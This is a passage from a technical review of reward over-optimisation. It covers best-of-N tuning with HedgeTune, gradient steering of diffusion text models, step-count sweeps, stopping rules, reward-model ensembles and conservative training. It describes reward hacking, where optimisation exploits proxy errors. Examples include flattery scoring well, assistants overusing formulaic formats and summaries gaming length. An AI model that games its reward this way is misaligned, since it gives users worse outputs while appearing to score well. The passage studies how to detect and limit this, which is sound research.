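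The theorem needs two qualifications. First, the rise may fall outside the usable range of N. With r(u) = 0.2 + 0.8u − u², the table predicts a rise and then a decline, but the rise happens only for N below 1, which has no practical meaning. The average drops from 0.267 at N = 1 to 0.233 at N = 2.

Second, the claim that quality turns at most once is too strong. For r(u) = 0.955u − 1.809u² + u³, average quality rises from 0.1245 at N = 1 to 0.1322 at N = 2, falls to 0.1285 at N = 6, then climbs towards 0.146. The claim would imply a steady rise here, because r rises at both ends. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The claim holds if r itself turns at most once, as it does when the proxy is wrong only about its top-scoring responses.

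Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem in HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting. It needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, where the true scores might come from a more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the N at which the average true reward stops changing:

∫ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0

For r(u) = u − u⁸/2, this reduces to 1/(N + 1)² = 4/(N + 8)², which gives N = 6. If r changes direction twice, the equation can have two solutions, one of which may be a minimum, so plotting the curve as well is useful.

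HedgeTune also works for soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N responses at random, with better odds for higher-scoring ones. The condition there is zero covariance between r(u) and u among the responses being picked. This is the statistical counterpart of the 90-degree condition, because at that point a slightly higher proxy score no longer goes with higher quality.

The researchers tested HedgeTune with small proxies trained on a larger reward model's preferences, using 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. HedgeTune found the settings at which true reward peaked where over-optimisation occurred. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, and the best choice was not to optimise.

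None of this applies directly to gradient steering. Best-of-N only changes how often each of the generator's ordinary responses appears, so r(u) stays the same as N grows. Gradient steps can produce outputs outside that ordinary range, and two outputs with the same proxy score may differ greatly in quality depending on how they were made. The quality of steered outputs could therefore change direction more than once as steps increase, even with a proxy for which quality under best-of-N would change direction only once.

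### Possible reasons for differences between datasets

In the step-count experiment with EntRGi, the judge's score seemed to peak at different values of M on the three prompt sets. Tejaswi and colleagues left the reason open. Several explanations are plausible, but some have more evidence than others.

One explanation is that some datasets leave less room for improvement at the start. In the two-dimensional example, a better start reduces the total gain and makes quality turn down at step 3 instead of step 7. Gao and colleagues' results support the smaller gain but not the earlier turn. Their 6-billion-parameter generator started better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Their best-of-N formula would give this result if α and β shrank in the same proportion. However, this is weak evidence because it comes from only two generators.

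The text data don't favour this explanation either. Without steering, the judge's scores were highest on RewardBench 2, where quality showed no decline within five steps, and lowest on JudgeBench, where quality seemed to peak earliest. This is the opposite of what the example predicts. However, a score of 4 on hard prompts may leave less room for improvement than a 4 on easy ones, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

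Reward-model accuracy is the explanation with the strongest general support. In the example, a larger e makes quality turn down earlier, and both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues found that quality peaked higher with better-trained proxies. The bound from Aouad and colleagues also suggests how accuracy might vary by dataset. If a type of prompt has a tenth as much relevant preference data, the useful KL budget shrinks by log 10, or about 2.3.

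For EntRGi's three reward models, Liu and colleagues report the following accuracies.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 61.3% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| 1.7B | 68.3% | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| 4B | 75.5% | 69.5% | 81.6% |

The RewardBench 2 figures aren't comparable with the others, because most of its questions involve four responses instead of two. All three models are less accurate on JudgeBench than on RM-Bench, which fits an earlier peak on JudgeBench. But if accuracy explained the difference, it should also matter when different reward models are used on the same prompt set, and it doesn't seem to. On JudgeBench, the judge's score peaked at M = 3 with every reward model. On RM-Bench, the fifth step lowered the score by about the same amount with the most accurate model as with the least accurate. The benchmarks also measure accuracy on other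 systems' responses, which may be a poor guide to accuracy on Dream's steered ones.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how steep the reward is. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training by reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to all the responses a generator is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The same reward model can separate one generator's responses well and another's poorly. The paper doesn't study steering, but a similar effect seems likely there because a steeper reward makes each step longer. In the first run of the two-dimensional example, doubling the slope of the proxy moves the peak in quality from step 7 to step 3, and the peak quality stays about the same. The best number of steps could therefore differ between two datasets only because the reward is steeper on one of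 them.

The reliability of the gradient could also matter. Random errors in the gradient mostly waste effort, because their inner product with the quality gradient averages out to zero. A consistent error is more harmful, since every step repeats it. The overshoot that Dandapanthula and Boffi found in image guidance comes from an error of this kind. For text, Tejaswi and colleagues argue that gradients are least reliable where the language model is unsure of a token. Their argument assumes that the reward model's scores get steadily less reliable as the input moves away from real tokens, which is reasonable but unproven. Quality might then turn down sooner on prompts that leave Dream more uncertain, but it is a conjecture that the three prompt sets differ enough in this uncertainty to explain their curves.

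The distance to the goal affects whether image steering works, but *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward* links it only to failure, not to an earlier decline in quality. In the two-dimensional example, starting farther away delays the decline because there is more to gain. Distance would make the decline start earlier only if the reward model became less accurate along the way. Wahi similarly notes that a method can move far in directions where the evaluator stays accurate, while a small change can exploit an error close to the starting point. No one has measured a comparable distance for the text prompts.

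The datasets may also differ less than they appear to. Quality is nearly flat around its peak, so a little noise in the judge's scores can change which step appears best. In the first run of the example, quality at steps 6, 7 and 8 differs by less than 1% of the total gain. If the true curves for the three prompt sets were all flat from M = 1 to M = 5 and the errors were independent, the sets would still have three different best settings 48% of the time. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the fifth step, which seemed to hurt on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench 2.

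Measuring the angle between the reward gradient and the external measure's gradient would help separate these explanations. Where the external measure is also a differentiable network, such as HPS v2 for images steered with PickScore, one can compute both gradients at every step and compare datasets. If the external gradient is close to zero when quality starts to fall, there was little left to improve. If it is still large but points away from the reward gradient, the reward model is steering in the wrong direction. The two networks may share errors, which would make the angle look smaller than it is, but an angle that passes 90 degrees consistently earlier on one dataset would be hard to explain as noise.

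## Choosing the number of steps and delaying the decline

A user can choose a step count without knowing why quality declines. The simplest way is to try several step counts on prompts set aside from the dataset, score the outputs with a measure the optimiser doesn't use, and keep the step count that scores best for that dataset. This takes many prompts when the differences in score are small. The alternatives are a rule for when to stop or a reward model that is harder to exploit, and each uses more computing time, lowers the reward, or both.

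### How many prompts a sweep needs

Suppose the true difference between two step counts is 0.05 on a judge's scale of 1 to 5, which is typical of the changes in the EntRGi step-count experiment. Assume also that scores at either setting vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the two settings' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The difference on a single prompt then has a standard deviation of

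s = √(0.6² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6²) = 0.6

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the sweep needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / 0.05² ≈ 1,130 prompts

Testing each setting on different prompts would double this to about 2,260 per setting, because the correlation would no longer help. If the settings shared the same prompts and the correlation were 0.8, 450 prompts would be enough. These spreads are assumptions, so anyone planning a sweep should measure them in a small pilot.

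With 320 prompts, the number in EntRGi's main experiments, the chance of detecting the difference is only 32%. However, the better setting would still have the higher average 93% of the time, and a wrong choice would lower quality by only 0.05. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to choose a setting, but not to show that quality has started to decline.

The computation needed to compare step counts depends on the method. EntRGi needs a separate run for each M, because the words fixed in one denoising step influence the next. Trying M = 1 to 5 takes 1,920 reward gradients per prompt, or about 2.2 million for 1,130 prompts. A judge that answers five questions about each response would also have to produce 28,250 scores. Noise optimisation needs less computation, because a 50-step run passes through every smaller step count and the user only has to save the intermediate pictures. HedgeTune,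 which tunes best-of-N, also needs outside scores.

### Why the winning score is too high

The setting with the highest average usually leads partly by luck. Khalaf and colleagues call the same effect in best-of-N the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

If a user tests five equally good step counts on the same 320 prompts, with the spreads assumed above, the best-scoring one's average will be about 0.03 too high, more than half of the difference the user is looking for. The bias is smaller when one step count is clearly better than the rest.

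Scoring the chosen setting on fresh prompts removes this bias. The bias may partly explain why M = 3 scored lower on JudgeBench in EntRGi's main results than in the step-count experiment. If several settings are too close to separate, the smallest step count is a sensible choice because it uses the least compute and gives the optimiser the least opportunity to exploit errors.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't help if the judge makes the same errors as the reward model. The sweep would then select too many steps, and the test set would appear to confirm the choice.

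### Stopping while improvement is still certain

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs no quality scores during the run, but it does need an upper limit θ on the angle between the gradients of the proxy and the true reward.

Suppose the optimiser has run into a limit and is now moving at an angle β to the proxy gradient. In the worst case, the true gradient lies θ away on the other side, so the optimiser is moving at an angle of θ + β to it. The true reward is certain to rise only while θ + β is below 90 degrees. The cosine of β equals the proxy's current gain per unit of movement divided by its steepest possible gain, so the condition becomes

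current gain / steepest gain > sin θ

If θ is 30 degrees, optimisation can continue until the gain falls to half its steepest value. If θ is 60 degrees, it has to stop at 87%. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality backwards, but the theorem has it the right way round.)

The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and quality can then fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues also assume that the proxy's gain per unit of movement keeps shrinking, in which case the rule stops at the point on the optimiser's path with the highest worst-case true reward. If the gain doesn't keep shrinking, the rule may stop at a worse point, but it still prevents a decline.

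The rule loses an average of 10% to 44% of the reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most would still be rising. The researchers knew the angle because they had constructed both rewards. A user would have to estimate it, for example from expert ratings, and a cautious estimate would stop the optimisation even sooner. Using the rule also requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each state, which in a large environment means many simulated runs.

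Test-time steering violates the assumption that both gradients are constant. Plain gradient ascent always moves straight along the proxy gradient, so β stays at 0 and the rule never stops it. But the angle between the two gradients changes, as in the two-dimensional example with coverage and flattery. A version of the rule for steering would need a limit on this angle that depends on how far the output has moved, and estimating that limit would require quality ratings of steered outputs.

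One could also apply the rule to the probabilities of all possible finished responses, because average reward is a linear function of those probabilities. The cosine of θ would then be the correlation between proxy and true scores over every possible response, counted equally. With a correlation of 0.9, optimisation could continue until the gain fell to 44% of its steepest value. But almost all possible strings are gibberish, so a correlation measured on ordinary responses may not be close to the correlation over all strings. There are also too many strings to compute directly how far the probabilities have moved.

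### Using several reward models

Noise penalties for images and EntRGi's entropy weighting control what the optimiser feeds to the reward model. Another approach is to make the reward model itself harder to exploit.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' set-up with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five small proxies on the same preference data, changing only the random seed, and combined the proxies' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

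Suppose four models give a response 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the variance is 4, so the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If all five models give another response 2.5 points, its mean, lowest score and penalised score are all 2.5. The first response then ranks higher by the mean, but the second ranks higher by both the lowest score and the penalised score.

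In the main best-of-N tests, the proxies had 44 million parameters and N went up to 12,500. All three combinations improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, or about 75% when a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately reversed. The two cautious combinations showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were reversed.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Using five proxies instead of four made little difference.

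Later results were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and give examples of errors that ensemble members share. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for overall quality wrote too much, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ones like Coste and colleagues', whose members shared their pretraining, but repeating the pretraining takes a lot of compute. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the ensemble smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy on GSM8K still rose and then fell.

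Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues tested gradient steering. Averaging the scores of five reward models would increase the number of reward gradients EntRGi computes per response at M = 3 from 384 to 1,920. Using the lowest score instead would still require running all five models at each step, but would need only one gradient, because only the lowest-scoring model affects the result.

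One model may always give the lowest score simply because the arbitrary constant in its scores is low. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that take less computing time, such as one shared network with several output layers, or a single model whose weights are the average of several models' weights. But ensemble members that share most of a network probably make more of the same errors.

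### Training the reward model on its own mistakes

Researchers who design proteins and robots face a similar problem. They train a network on past experiments to predict a design's quality, then improve a design by following the network's gradient. Many of these tasks have a simulator or a table of measurements, so researchers can check true quality after every step.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to expect this kind of optimisation. At each training update, they start from designs in the data and take 50 gradient steps to raise the network's score R. Training then lowers the scores of the resulting designs and raises those of the original ones. The loss is

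½ E_data[(R(x) − y)²] + α (E_steered[R(x)] − E_data[R(x)])

where y is a design's measured quality. The method adjusts α to keep the gap in brackets below a limit, which is 0.5 for continuous designs on a scale where measured quality has a standard deviation of 1. If 50 steps raise the average score by 3, α grows until they raise it by no more than 0.5.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and an idealised network, the score doesn't overestimate the average quality of designs reached within those 50 steps. The proof doesn't cover longer runs, so they also use 50 steps when optimising the final design.

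With an ordinary network, true quality was good at a carefully chosen step count but soon declined with more steps, while with the conservative network it stayed high. This is direct evidence that training can delay the decline, though a network that barely lets the design move would also look stable.

The results for individual tasks show the downside of the stability. Each method produced 128 designs. The table gives the median design's true score, which is closer than the best design's score to what a user gets from a single steered output. The methods in the last four columns all use gradient ascent.

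| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary network | Ensemble, lowest score | Ensemble, mean | Conservative network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
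| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.497 |
| DNA for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, where ordinary gradient ascent did badly, the ensembles helped somewhat and the conservative network helped much more, but its median design beat the best one already in the data by at most 0.001. On the superconductor and protein-binding tasks, ordinary ascent worked well and the conservative network produced much less improvement. The best of its 128 designs beat the best one in the data on every task, so conservative training is more useful to someone who can test many designs than to someone who takes a single output.

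According to the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), the "true" score in the superconductor result comes from another trained model, a random forest, rather than from measurements of the new materials, so the result needs some caution.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, added a penalty for networks whose average prediction would change a lot if their weights changed slightly. They varied the number of steps on the superconductor and protein-binding tasks. Both ordinary and conservative networks did worse with the penalty at first, but overtook the unpenalised versions as the steps increased. This suggests that the step count still mattered with conservative training. The penalty improved the conservative network's best design on all six tasks, but by no more than the typical spread between runs.

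*SOO-Bench* argues that such methods should aim to keep scoring above their starting data throughout the run, and that the benchmark behind these results can hardly measure this. A similar test would be useful for text and image steering, where most studies report quality at only a few step counts.

Conservative training adds no computation to a gradient step at test time, but its 50 extra gradients make each training update take roughly 50 times as much computation. Trabucco and colleagues' network had only two hidden layers, whereas for a reward model with billions of parameters, the user would probably have to use fewer inner steps or apply the penalty to only some of the updates. The penalty should still work for a reward model, because it compares two average scores and any constant added to both cancels out. It could also lower the scores of the soft inputs that text steering exploits.

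### Stopping separately for each prompt

A single step count is a compromise between prompts. In the two-dimensional example, quality peaked at step 7 from a poor start but at step 3 from a good one. A signal measured during each run could in principle show when to stop it.

Drift, how far the output has moved from what the generator would have produced, needs the least computation of these signals. EntRGi already has the original logits in every denoising step, so computing the KL divergence between the original and edited probabilities would add almost no work. But drift doesn't show whether a change is helpful or harmful. A limit on drift caps the amount of optimisation without detecting errors, and the user would still need a sweep to choose the limit.

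Disagreement between reward models is more closely related to error. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pairs of reward models ranked summaries less similarly as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. In Coste and colleagues' runs without label noise, the variance between the five proxies almost tripled when the generator was trained on their mean. They used disagreement as a penalty, though, not to decide when to stop.

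Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score, and the expected disagreement between them, are

error in the mean: σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

disagreement: σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For five judges whose errors each have standard deviation σ = 1, raising the correlation between those errors, ρ, from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the error variance of their average score from 0.36 to 0.84 but reduces their disagreement from 0.64 to 0.16. The less reliable group therefore appears more certain. Better analysis of the scores can't solve this, because if every judge overrates a response by one point, the scores are the same as if the response were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as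 human ratings or checkable answers, can distinguish the two cases.

The arbitrary constants are a problem here too, because differences between them look like disagreement between the models. Subtracting each model's score for the unsteered output from its score for the steered output removes the constants, so a stopping rule should compare the models' gains, not their raw scores.

A simpler rule would be to steer with one reward model and stop when a second one's score no longer rises. For small steps, this checks the 90-degree condition using the second model as a stand-in for true quality, but without computing the second model's gradient. If the first model's total gains after steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 1.4 and 1.9, and the second's are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, the rule keeps the output from step 2.

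This requires one extra scoring per step, but errors that both models share would still delay stopping. The second model also couldn't serve as the external quality measure, because choosing the step where its score peaks brings back the winner's curse.

The rule suits noise optimisation, where every step produces a finished picture. EntRGi takes its gradient steps on unfinished and partly soft drafts, which the second model may score as unreliably as the first does. Generating a complete response at each M from 1 to 5 and letting the second model choose would be safer, but it takes five times as many reward gradients as M = 3 alone. The same computing time could produce more best-of-N samples, so a fair test would compare both methods and the best fixed step count on fresh prompts.
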